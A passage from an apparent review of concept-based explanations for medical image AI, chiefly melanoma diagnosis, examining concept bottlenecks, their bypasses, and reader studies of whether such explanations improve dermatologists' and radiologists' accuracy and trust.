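Alshami and colleagues think the models memorised the usual combination of features for each species. A dermatology model that did the same would recognise a melanoma as a whole and then report the features that melanomas usually have. Its list would look convincing and often be correct, but it would be wrong for an unusual melanoma, which is when a dermatologist would most want to check the features.

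These results come from images of birds and everyday objects, as does much of the research on bottlenecks. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, 15 used SkinCon and 10 used derm7pt.

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether a concept score responds to the concept it is named after. They trained an image generator on 3,611 dermoscopic images and based the concept scores on the generator's internal code for each image. To check a concept such as streaks, the software shifts this code in steps to raise or lower the streak score, generates a new image at each step, and marks the pixels that change consistently. The score probably responds to streaks if they appear or fade at the edge of the lesion, but not if a ruler appears instead.

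The model then diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two of seven features, a rule anyone can check by hand. The model's average F1 score for detecting the features was 63%. F1 combines precision, the share of reported features that are present, with recall, the share of present features that the model reports. If both were 63%, 37 of every 100 features in its explanations would be wrong. Chanda and colleagues' system also scored 63% on these images, but it needed outlines of the features for training.

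Fang and colleagues report that their method locates features more precisely than other methods, but they support this only with example pictures. Their skin images came with expert outlines, so they could have measured how much the located features overlapped with those outlines. The method also depends on the generator, which may change several features at once if they usually occur together.

### Routes around the bottleneck

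Leakage and poor grounding can affect even a strict bottleneck. A bypass removes the guarantee itself, because the diagnosis also depends on image information outside the concepts:

diagnosis = f(concept scores, other image features)

The residual term in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc bottleneck is one example. Suppose two lesions have identical concept scores, which contribute 0.4 to the melanoma score of each. If the residual adds 0.3 for one lesion and subtracts 0.6 for the other, their totals are 0.7 and −0.2, and they may get opposite diagnoses. The dermatologist can still calculate how correcting a concept score changes the concept part of the total, but the residual may outweigh that part. Other designs add unnamed scores, which have the same effect.

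In a model with separate outputs for the concepts and the diagnosis, correcting a concept doesn't change the diagnosis. The two outputs may still usually agree because they share internal features and training images, so their agreement doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on the concepts.

Some designs combine both arrangements. Skirzyński and colleagues tested one called ECBM, which predicts the class from the image until a user makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. The concepts shown with the first answer therefore don't explain it. On the robots, ECBM's accuracy fell from 87.3% before any corrections to 85.0% after one accurate correction, then rose to 91.0% after all of them.

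The concepts themselves can also hide a bypass. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and f receives the whole list. In the robot test with missing foot shapes, Skirzyński and colleagues recovered the shape of an unfamiliar foot from these lists with 99% accuracy, although none of the concepts described that shape.

### Concept activation vectors and written lists of criteria

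TCAV guarantees less than a bottleneck because its score describes a whole class of images rather than a single diagnosis. The concept activation vector also depends on the example images, so if most of the veil examples contain a ruler, the vector may partly represent rulers.

A post-hoc bottleneck built from such vectors does carry the guarantee if it has no residual. Akash and colleagues object that such bottlenecks replace the final part of the classifier, so the model being explained is no longer the one in use. A hospital would have to adopt the new model to benefit from the guarantee.

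Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can write explanations that look like those of a concept bottleneck model. For example, a model might diagnose a mole as melanoma and list an atypical network and a blue-white veil. But nothing requires the diagnosis to follow from the list, and the model could write the same list beside "nevus". Asking for the list first doesn't solve this, because the model can still use the image when it writes the diagnosis. The list is then a post-hoc explanation or, at best, a bottleneck that the model can bypass.

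The list becomes a real bottleneck if a separate rule computes the diagnosis only from the list. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that in some existing software, a language model already answers fixed questions and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into a decision. In dermatology, the model could answer one question for each of the seven criteria, and an ordinary program could add up the points. Two lesions with the same answers would then always get the same result.

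| Method | Do equal concept scores or answers guarantee equal diagnoses? | Effect of correcting a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | Yes | Exactly calculable |
| Bottleneck with a residual | No | Calculable for the concept part, but the residual may outweigh it |
| Separate outputs for concepts and diagnosis | No | None |
| TCAV | No | Nothing to correct, since it describes a whole class of images |
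| Vision-language model that writes both the list and the diagnosis | No | Unpredictable |
| Vision-language model that answers fixed questions, with a separate rule | Yes | Exactly calculable |

The last design can still leak information if the rule uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Its grounding also needs testing, because the model may answer "yes" to the veil question only because the lesion looks like a melanoma. A developer could test this by editing the veil out of some photographs and asking the question again. Such tests matter especially for written explanations, which Kayser and colleagues found can increase over-reliance.

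## Do concept-based explanations help dermatologists and other clinicians?

Explanations that use named features make clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI system, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak. Most of it comes from two experiments with dermatologists. In the first, dermatologists were not significantly more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. In the second, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations, but the AI system did not compute its diagnosis from the features it displayed.

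Few researchers have tested whether concept-based explanations help clinicians. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 93 papers from 2023 on AI for skin lesions. Only three compared dermatologists' performance with and without AI, while 66 compared AI systems with each other. Six of the 51 studies with clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested concept-based methods.

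### Training a system on dermatologists' reasons

For the first experiment, Chanda and colleagues used all the biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi in HAM10000, a total of 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. They told 14 board-certified dermatologists the diagnosis of each lesion. The dermatologists then used a fixed list to choose the features that explained the diagnosis, and outlined where they saw them. One dermatologist labelled all 3,611 images and the others labelled 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion was labelled by at least two people. A feature counted as present if any of them had chosen it.

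The list has ten melanoma features, such as grey patterns, white lines and black dots at the edge, and eight nevus features, such as a single pattern in a single colour. The network predicts which features are present, and a fixed rule then diagnoses melanoma if there are two or more melanoma features and nevus otherwise. Chanda and colleagues chose two as the threshold because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. They note that the seven-point checklist works similarly.

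The network also had to look in the right places. During training, the researchers computed a Grad-CAM map A for each feature and compared it with the dermatologists' outline H, which is 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere:

overlap = 2 × Σ(A × H) ÷ (ΣA + ΣH)

attention loss = 1 − average overlap

total loss = feature error + 10 × attention loss

Suppose a map A for "grey patterns" has four cells with values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The dermatologist outlined the first and third cells, so H is 1 in those cells and 0 in the others. The sum of A × H is 1.4, and A and H each add up to 2. The overlap is therefore (2 × 1.4) ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.7, and the attention loss is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. Training changes the network's weights to reduce this loss, which moves the map's high values towards the outlined areas.

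The finished system had a balanced accuracy of 81% on test images, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet50, so the features did not reduce its accuracy. Its heatmaps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues take this as a sign that their system relies less on false associations. They may be right, but they had trained it to put its heat inside the outlines, so the higher ratio partly reflects how well the training worked.

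### Diagnosing the same moles three times

The reader study had 116 participants who completed all three phases: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus a repeat of one lesion. In the first phase they worked unaided, chose features from the list and outlined them. At least two weeks later they saw the same lesions with the system's diagnosis, and after at least two more weeks they saw them with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation named features, outlined them on the photograph and described the evidence as strong or weak. The researchers did not tell participants that the lesions were the same in each phase.

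Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The gain from the diagnosis was clearly larger than chance would explain, but the further gain from the explanation was not. When the explanation was added, 52 participants improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | Statistically significant change? |
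|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 | Yes |

Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but in the table both averages rose by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scales, or 3% to 4%. The reported percentages are probably higher because the researchers calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged those changes. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean score has not changed.

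Accuracy barely changed, perhaps because explanations made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. With only two possible diagnoses, clinicians are right when they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one. If the system is right about 81 of 100 lesions, the published rates imply that clinicians who see only its diagnosis accept about 65 of the 81 correct answers and 12 of the 19 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept about 67 and 13, so they gain one or two correct diagnoses and lose about one. This calculation is rough, and the rise in agreement with wrong answers could be chance (the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to +10.9 points).

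Even with explanations, the clinicians scored lower than the system did alone. Copying all of the system's answers would have raised their average score on these images, but doing so would be dangerous in a hospital where the system performs worse.

Clinicians who used dermoscopy more often tended to benefit slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Terms such as "polymorphous vessels" are of little help to clinicians who seldom look for these features.

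The accuracy figures also do not show whether explanations led clinicians to leave fewer melanomas in place. Participants could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as "nevus". They therefore marked a dermatologist wrong if she answered "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma, although she would have removed it and the laboratory would have found the cancer.

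### A small gain in the eye-tracking study

In the second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They saw the images first with the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. There was no unaided phase. One group worked online while a webcam tracked their eyes, and the other wore a more precise, dedicated eye tracker.

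The P-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

| Group | Dermatologists | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | Gain in points | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| Both | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 | 0.013 |

The smaller group had a similar gain of 2.3 points, but 25 people are too few to distinguish that from chance, so the result is not evidence that explanations failed there. The overall gain of 2.8 points is modest. For a dermatologist who sees 16 images, each image counts for 6.25 points, so the gain is less than half an image. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

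Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain and the 2024 study did not. The new system was more accurate, participants only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the most confident explanation. They say that the earlier study displayed every predicted feature, including doubtful ones, which may have confused people. (The 2024 paper describes a more selective display, limited to features with a confidence above 0.7, or the most confident one if none reached that level.)

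The true gain may be the same in both studies. Estimated from the P-values, it was somewhere between about −1 and +3 points in the first study and about +0.5 and +5 in the second. Both ranges are compatible with a true benefit of one or two points.

In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists made more fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) when they disagreed with the system. Without explanations, they averaged 19.6 fixations per case when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations on the screen, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. The difference was similar in both phases, so there is no sign that explanations prompted a closer check. It is also unclear whether disagreement caused the extra fixations, because a difficult lesion can lead to both. The counts cover the whole case and do not separate looks at the explanation from looks at the lesion.

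### A diagnosis that does not come from the features

The two studies used different systems, which affects what their explanations mean. The 2024 system could learn only from images that dermatologists had labelled with features. Chanda and colleagues gave the new network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so images with feature labels trained both outputs and the rest could still train the diagnosis. The new network's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the internal test images, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic that had contributed no training images, the two were about equal, at 76.9% and 77.1%.

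After this change, the system no longer guaranteed that lesions with the same features get the same diagnosis. The 2024 system needs at least two melanoma features to diagnose melanoma. If it detects exactly two and a dermatologist sees that one is really a hair, she knows the diagnosis should change to "nevus". In the 2025 system, the same discovery would not change the diagnosis, and the system could even return "melanoma" for a lesion in which it finds no melanoma features.

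The researchers could apply the old two-feature rule to the new feature output and count how often the result differs from the system's diagnosis. Frequent differences would mean that many explanations had little to do with the diagnoses beside them.

The guarantee did not fully hold for users of the 2024 system either. If the screen showed only features above 0.7, a melanoma diagnosis based on grey patterns at 0.8 and white lines at 0.6 would have appeared with only the grey patterns. The dermatologist could not have worked out the rule's result from the features shown.

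The gain in accuracy came from the system without a guarantee. The system with the guarantee produced no significant gain. The gain may still be real, because a named feature may help by reminding a dermatologist to look for grey patterns, whether or not the model used them. But in that case a good checklist might help as much, and the reminder would not protect her when the explanation does not match the diagnosis.

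### Labels from people who knew the answer

The dermatologists who labelled the training images knew each diagnosis before they chose any features. Chanda and colleagues did this to avoid losing images to misdiagnosis. But someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will look for melanoma features, and may label a doubtful grey area a "grey pattern" when she would have ignored it in a nevus. A network trained on labels with this confirmation bias may learn to report grey patterns whenever a lesion looks like a melanoma overall.

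The list made this more likely. With one exception, choosing a nevus feature implies that the lesion has no distinct melanoma features, so an annotator who knows the diagnosis already knows which half of the list to use. The exception is "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma. Annotators can't see in a photograph that a lesion only simulates melanoma, so to choose this feature they have to know that the lesion isn't one.

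One annotator chose "melanoma simulator" for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus diagnosis. Many participants disagreed with it. The term gives little information because it means only that the lesion looks malignant but is benign, and it doesn't identify any feature the dermatologist could check.

A second group of dermatologists could label a sample of the images without knowing the diagnoses. If they marked grey patterns in far fewer of the melanomas than the first group did, or in far more of the nevi, the original labels would contain information about the diagnosis that did not come from the images.

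Even without that problem, it is hard to say what a correct explanation would be. The features chosen by two clinicians overlapped by 0.28 on average, but the median was close to zero, so about half of the pairs chose practically nothing in common. The system's overlap with clinicians was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, and the system did match clinicians about as well as they matched each other, but that is a low standard. Overlap was higher when both the system and the clinician diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23).

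The outlined regions have their own weakness because they come from Grad-CAM. The attention loss rewarded plausible maps, meaning ones that resembled dermatologists' drawings. To test whether the maps were also faithful, the researchers scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and measured how much the output changed. That is a reasonable check on the system as a whole. For an individual patient, though, a region in a sensible place is weaker evidence than it would be from a network trained without this loss, because this network was trained to put its regions there.

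### Repeated images and no heatmap group

In both studies, everyone saw the explanations last. By then, participants were diagnosing the same lesions for the third time in the 2024 study and the second time in the 2025 study. They may have improved through practice, or because they had thought about a difficult lesion between rounds. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians have a poor memory for medical images, but the research they cite is on radiology, and dermatologists can benefit from practice without recognising the lesions. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice, without explanations, would have shown how much of the 2.8 points came from repetition.

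Both studies compared explanations with no explanation, and neither included a group that saw an ordinary heatmap, so they cannot show that named features work better than coloured regions. The explanations also combined text, outlines and, in the 2024 study, a statement about the strength of the evidence, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these parts. The gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are about the same size as the mostly uncertain gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points from heatmaps in the experiments on brain tumours and respiratory failure. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but these numbers are no evidence that concepts work better.

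The images also weren't typical of routine practice. Half the lesions were melanomas, and all had looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Most moles a dermatologist sees are plainly benign, and an explanation that helps with borderline cases might only slow her down with the rest.

### Does trust in a matching reason reflect checking or bias?

In the 2024 study, the overall correlation between trust and matching reasons was very weak, but it differed by diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 when the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a nevus. They suspect that the odd "melanoma simulator" explanation disrupted the pattern for nevi. Even a correlation of 0.23 is small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how clinicians ranked their trust.

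The correlation for melanoma could come from sensible checking or from confirmation bias. As with a convincing heatmap, matching reasons justify extra trust only if they are more common when the shared diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a dermatologist and the system agree on "melanoma" for 100 lesions and are right about 80. If their reasons match in 40 of the 80 correct cases and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, then 40 of the 50 matching cases are correct. That is still 80%, so a match gives her no reason for extra trust. If the reasons instead match in only four of the wrong cases, then 40 of the 44 matching cases are correct, or 91%, and extra trust is justified.

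The first outcome is a concern because when the dermatologist and the system both misjudge a nevus, the same grey area has often misled them. The system also learned its features from dermatologists and may have learned their habits too, so its agreement may not be an independent second opinion.

Another result from the study is slight evidence that clinicians did not check the explanations carefully. The system told them when its evidence was weak, but their average trust was 6.96 in those cases and 6.95 when the evidence was strong. If they had been weighing the system's reasons, they should have trusted the weak ones less. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower when the evidence was weak (7.69, compared with 7.82).

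These results do not settle the question, but Chanda and colleagues have published the data from their reader study. Other researchers could therefore count, without running a new experiment, how often the dermatologist's and the AI's reasons match when they agree on a correct diagnosis and when they agree on a wrong one.

### The explanations that dermatologists stopped opening

An explanation also has to help clinicians enough to justify the time it takes. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several kinds of AI support on 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants sorted skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first unaided and then with one kind of support.

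Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI showed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when the AI showed similar images with known diagnoses. Participants took 16.5 seconds on average with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer and fewer of the images as the test went on. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help either, probably because it does not identify which of the seven diagnoses is right.

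Similar images differ from concepts because the user has to work out what the images have in common. Named features require less of this work, which may be an advantage. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that clinicians will use an explanation just because it is on the screen. In the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, by contrast, 16 readers became more accurate with similar cases, so the usefulness of examples seems to depend on the task and the display.

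Tschandl and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong advice. For 155 participants, they altered the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median change went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. The researchers left open whether explanations would reduce this risk. The two melanoma studies that followed did not answer this convincingly, because neither deliberately gave wrong advice and the system made few errors of its own.

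The same paper has one of the best examples of a concept that did help people. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network gave unusual weight to the skin around actinic keratoses, rough patches that are caused by sunlight and can turn into cancer. The researchers realised that the surrounding skin always shows sun damage, which people often miss because they concentrate on the lesion. After they taught medical students to look for it, the students' share of correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

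Here experts got an idea from a heatmap and turned it into a named feature, which the students then used without needing an explanation for each patient. The case also shows that heat outside the lesion is not always a fault. An attention loss that pulls all the heat inside dermatologists' outlines might have prevented the network from finding this sign, and Chanda and colleagues accept that their approach gives up patterns that people do not already know.

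### Named features in lung, breast and fetal scans

Outside dermatology, the study most relevant to over-reliance is *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024). It used a system that scores a lung nodule's roundness, edge, texture and spikes, and can show a typical example for each score. Six radiologists judged 36 nodules, chosen so that half of the system's predictions were wrong. They saw only the prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and examples for the last 12.

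The radiologists did best with both scores and examples when the prediction was right, but worst with both when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the prediction was wrong. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in the system's wrong predictions when they were shown more explanation. Still, five of the six said that the scores helped them judge malignancy, and some valued the scores as a reminder of the criteria. An explanation that radiologists like and that follows their own reasoning can therefore still make an error more persuasive.

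The study is too small to show how large this effect is. Each type of explanation accompanied only six wrong predictions, and the nodules differed between explanation types, so some may have been harder. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of a scan they could scroll through, which may have made them more willing to accept help.

Statements of certainty can mislead in a similar way. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment on breast cancer by Asan and co-authors, 28 healthcare professionals trusted the AI much more when it displayed a high confidence score, but they then relied on it too much and became less accurate. A phrase such as "strong evidence of grey patterns" might have the same effect on dermatologists.

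Clinicians sometimes use an explanation to reject a wrong answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that all eight radiologists in its reader study first judged benign. The system then wrongly called it malignant. Seven of the eight thought the system was focusing on the wrong region, and seven kept their diagnosis. This is how an explanation should work, but the researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and the radiologists may have kept their diagnosis only because they were already sure of it.

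The same eight radiologists also revised the lesion descriptions they considered inaccurate, and the system recomputed its diagnoses from the revised descriptions. This trial is valuable because it used real corrections, while most research on correcting concepts simulates a user who is always right. The radiologists' descriptions differed from the originals, as one would expect given the disagreement among dermatologists.

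In the largest study of concept-based explanations in Ud Din and colleagues' review, Bashir and colleagues worked with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. Their system explains its assessment of fetal ultrasound scans by outlining anatomical landmarks and rating image quality. Clinicians found the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. The radiologists in the lung study also found their explanations useful. Ud Din and colleagues rate the ultrasound study's risk of bias as low and count it as one of only four in real clinical settings. But they classify it as measuring whether clinicians understood the explanations and found them useful, not whether clinicians made better decisions.

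Another fetal ultrasound experiment, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did measure performance. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of the fetus from 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the AI's prediction and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation based on typical image parts. The last improvement could easily be due to chance. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) adds that the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence without significantly changing their trust or reliance, and that some clinicians did worse with them. The pattern closely resembles the one in the 2024 melanoma study, although the ultrasound explanations showed examples instead of naming features.

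Some studies are designed in a way that cannot show whether explanations help clinicians. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists read breast ultrasound images unaided and then received typical examples, contribution scores and a probability of cancer all at once. This design cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the probability.

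### Heatmaps and concepts on prostate MRI

Ud Din and colleagues compared three prostate MRI studies, which together come closest to a direct comparison of heatmaps and concept-based explanations. In each of two studies by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists assessed heatmaps and similar methods. The radiologists did not detect lesions more accurately, and in the later study they reported low trust, poor understanding and no clinical value. Their main complaint was that the maps marked the wrong places. In the third study, by Hamm and colleagues, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations. Their understanding, trust and accuracy on PI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for prostate MRI, all improved.

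Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether one is given. That may be true, but three separate studies cannot establish it, because they differed in their systems, readers, tasks and the quality of their underlying models. If Gulum and colleagues' maps marked the wrong places because their model was poor at finding lesions, concept names from the same model might have been just as bad.

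The contrast is also less clear because Hamm and colleagues used Grad-CAM as well as TCAV, according to Ud Din and colleagues' list of methods. The radiologists in that study therefore had both heatmaps and concepts. The combination may partly explain the results, as it did when Kayser and colleagues gave doctors both a heatmap and a written explanation for chest X-rays.

Clinicians' stated preferences are a little more consistent. In a study of the digestive tract by Storås and colleagues, five gastroenterologists compared concept-based explanations with gradient-based heatmaps and considered the concepts more clinically relevant. A sample of five only suggests what specialists prefer, and it is unknown whether the concepts would have changed any of their diagnoses.

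## Do clinicians reject heatmaps, and what is required for clinical use?

Most clinicians surveyed rate heatmaps as clear and trustworthy. Some groups have rated them poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The best-known objections come from AI researchers. Neither EU nor US law requires an imaging product to show a heatmap or a concept-based explanation, and the EU's new transparency duties for medical AI do not apply until August 2028.

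### What surveys of clinicians have found

Chanda and colleagues cite two articles for the rejection of post-hoc methods in medicine, one by Rudin and one by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Both articles are arguments about what the methods can do, and neither reports a survey of clinicians. Rudin is a computer scientist. Oakden-Rayner is a radiologist, but one radiologist's argument doesn't show how many colleagues agree with it.

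By contrast, Karagoz and colleagues surveyed 97 clinicians from several specialties, who gave Grad-CAM explanations of chest X-rays high ratings for understandability and trust. This was the broadest survey in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. The table shows the direction of the results for every study in the review that explicitly measured such opinions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
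|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover every type of explanation, not just heatmaps. In 21 of the 51 studies, a few specialists inspected the explanations or clinicians filled in a questionnaire, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. None of the studies followed clinicians over time, so the ratings may reflect first impressions and might be lower among radiologists who have seen many misplaced heatmaps.

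Dermatologists have been asked for their views less often. Allen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues showed two dermatologists five kinds of visual explanation for melanoma diagnoses. The dermatologists preferred Grad-CAM and a variant called Grad-CAM++, which also agreed best with the areas they considered relevant. They may therefore have preferred maps that matched their own opinion, which is a sign of plausibility, not faithfulness.

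The clearest rejection came from the radiologists in Gulum and colleagues' later study of prostate MRI, but they objected mainly to maps that marked the wrong places and might have accepted accurate ones. The gastroenterologists who preferred concepts to heatmaps did not necessarily reject heatmaps either.

### When the colours hide the lesion

Even a faithful heatmap covers part of the image with a coloured overlay. This is a particular problem in dermoscopy, where colour is evidence. If a translucent yellow patch covers a blue-white veil, the dermatologist can no longer judge how blue the veil is. On a chest X-ray, the overlay obscures shades of grey, but the radiologist doesn't have to distinguish its colours from those of the disease.

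Designers can avoid the problem and still show where the relevant regions are. Chanda and colleagues' system outlines these regions, which leaves the skin inside them visible. Another solution is a button that hides the explanation. The developers of CheXplain, a chest X-ray tool that Allen and colleagues describe, recommended one so that physicians could choose how much explanation to see. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the opacity and position of an overlay can change how clinicians respond to it, whether or not it is accurate.

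### A pointer or a reason?

Clinicians can like heatmaps and still want better explanations, because they use AI in different ways. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites interviews by Cai and colleagues in which some users saw the AI's role as drawing a pathologist's attention to suspicious regions. One said its output "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist would examine those regions anyway. The interpretability gap hardly matters to this user because she expects to judge the region's contents herself, but she may miss a suspicious region if the AI fails to mark it.

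Other clinicians want to know the reasons for an output. Chanda and colleagues cite a survey by Tonekaboni and colleagues in which clinicians wanted to know which patient characteristics had determined the output. Physicians consulted by CheXplain's developers asked for probabilities and for explanations based on professional knowledge. Referring physicians, who are not specialists in reading X-rays, also expected the tool to annotate the image.

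CheXplain reports that physicians tried to understand the AI's results only when they were relevant to their own hypothesis or list of possible diagnoses. This saves time, and a busy doctor may not be able to do more. But a physician with confirmation bias would behave similarly, so a design that shows only what the user asks for could hide evidence against the user's diagnosis.

### Feeling informed and being informed

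Favourable ratings of an explanation's clarity are weaker evidence when clinicians overestimate how well they understand it. Wysocki and colleagues tested for this with 27 ophthalmologists, who saw six types of AI output and explanation. According to Ud Din and colleagues, actual comprehension varied significantly between the types, and the ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought.

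Ud Din and colleagues go further and conclude that self-reports systematically overestimate comprehension and clinical benefit, but their evidence for such a general claim is weak. Besides the study of ophthalmologists, they rely on Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, in which physicians' ratings of an explanation did not correlate with how long they had looked at it. This gives reason to distrust the ratings but doesn't show that they were too high. The experiment also concerned sepsis treatment, not heatmaps.

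A better survey would include a short test of whether clinicians understood the explanation. After rating a heatmap, they could predict what the model would output if a ruler covered the highlighted area, or say whether the map shows the disease or the pixels that influenced the score. Researchers could then compare the clinicians' answers with their ratings.

### Why heatmaps still dominate research

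Reviewers have counted explanation methods differently, so their totals are not directly comparable. The first row of the table gives the results of the 2022 skin cancer review that Chanda and colleagues cite. CAM (class activation mapping) is the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

| Source of the count | Studies covered | Methods used |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | 29 on dermoscopic images | 27 post-hoc, including 7 with CAM, 5 with Grad-CAM and 7 with retrieval of similar images |
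| Allen and colleagues | 26 on skin cancer, 2019 to 2024 | 17 with image-based explanations, including 7 with Grad-CAM; 8 with text based on concepts |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 51 with clinicians, all medical imaging | 37 with heatmaps or similar methods, including 20 with Grad-CAM; 6 with concepts |

The often-quoted figure of 27 out of 29 studies covers all post-hoc methods, not only heatmaps. Seven of the 27 explained a diagnosis by retrieving similar images. The later count of skin cancer studies suggests that concept-based explanations have become more common, but it used a different search and different categories. Concept-based explanations can also be post-hoc. Studies with clinicians still usually use heatmaps.

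Heatmaps are easy to produce because post-hoc methods come ready-made and need no expert labels. Chanda and colleagues also suspect that developers avoid built-in explanations because many of them reduce accuracy, although their own system did not have this problem.

Low standards of evaluation make heatmaps even easier to publish. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included an explanation, but only one formally measured its quality. A researcher could therefore publish a heatmap without testing its faithfulness, while a wrong diagnosis would count against the model. Clinicians who might object may never see the work, since only 12 of the 51 studies with clinicians appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians.

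### Is validation enough?

Ghassemi and colleagues think hospitals should rely on rigorous internal and external validation, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the source of its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere. They consider validation a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, such as safety and protection against bias.

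Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. They evaluated ADAE, an open-source melanoma classifier that gives no explanations, on suspicious lesions from patients at eight German university hospitals. They set the model's threshold with data from one hospital and tested the model on data from the other seven, where 653 of the 1,571 lesions were melanomas. The dermatologists made their diagnoses by examining the same patients.

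| | Melanomas caught (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 (92%) | 618 (67%) | 79.8% |
| Dermatologists | 479 (73%) | 760 (83%) | 78.1% |

At one hospital, the model cleared only 9 of the 27 lesions that were not melanomas, while the dermatologists cleared 16. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that larger lesions, more lesions without pigment and older patients may explain the difference. The sample is small, but a hospital would want to find such a problem before relying on the model, and could do so without a heatmap.

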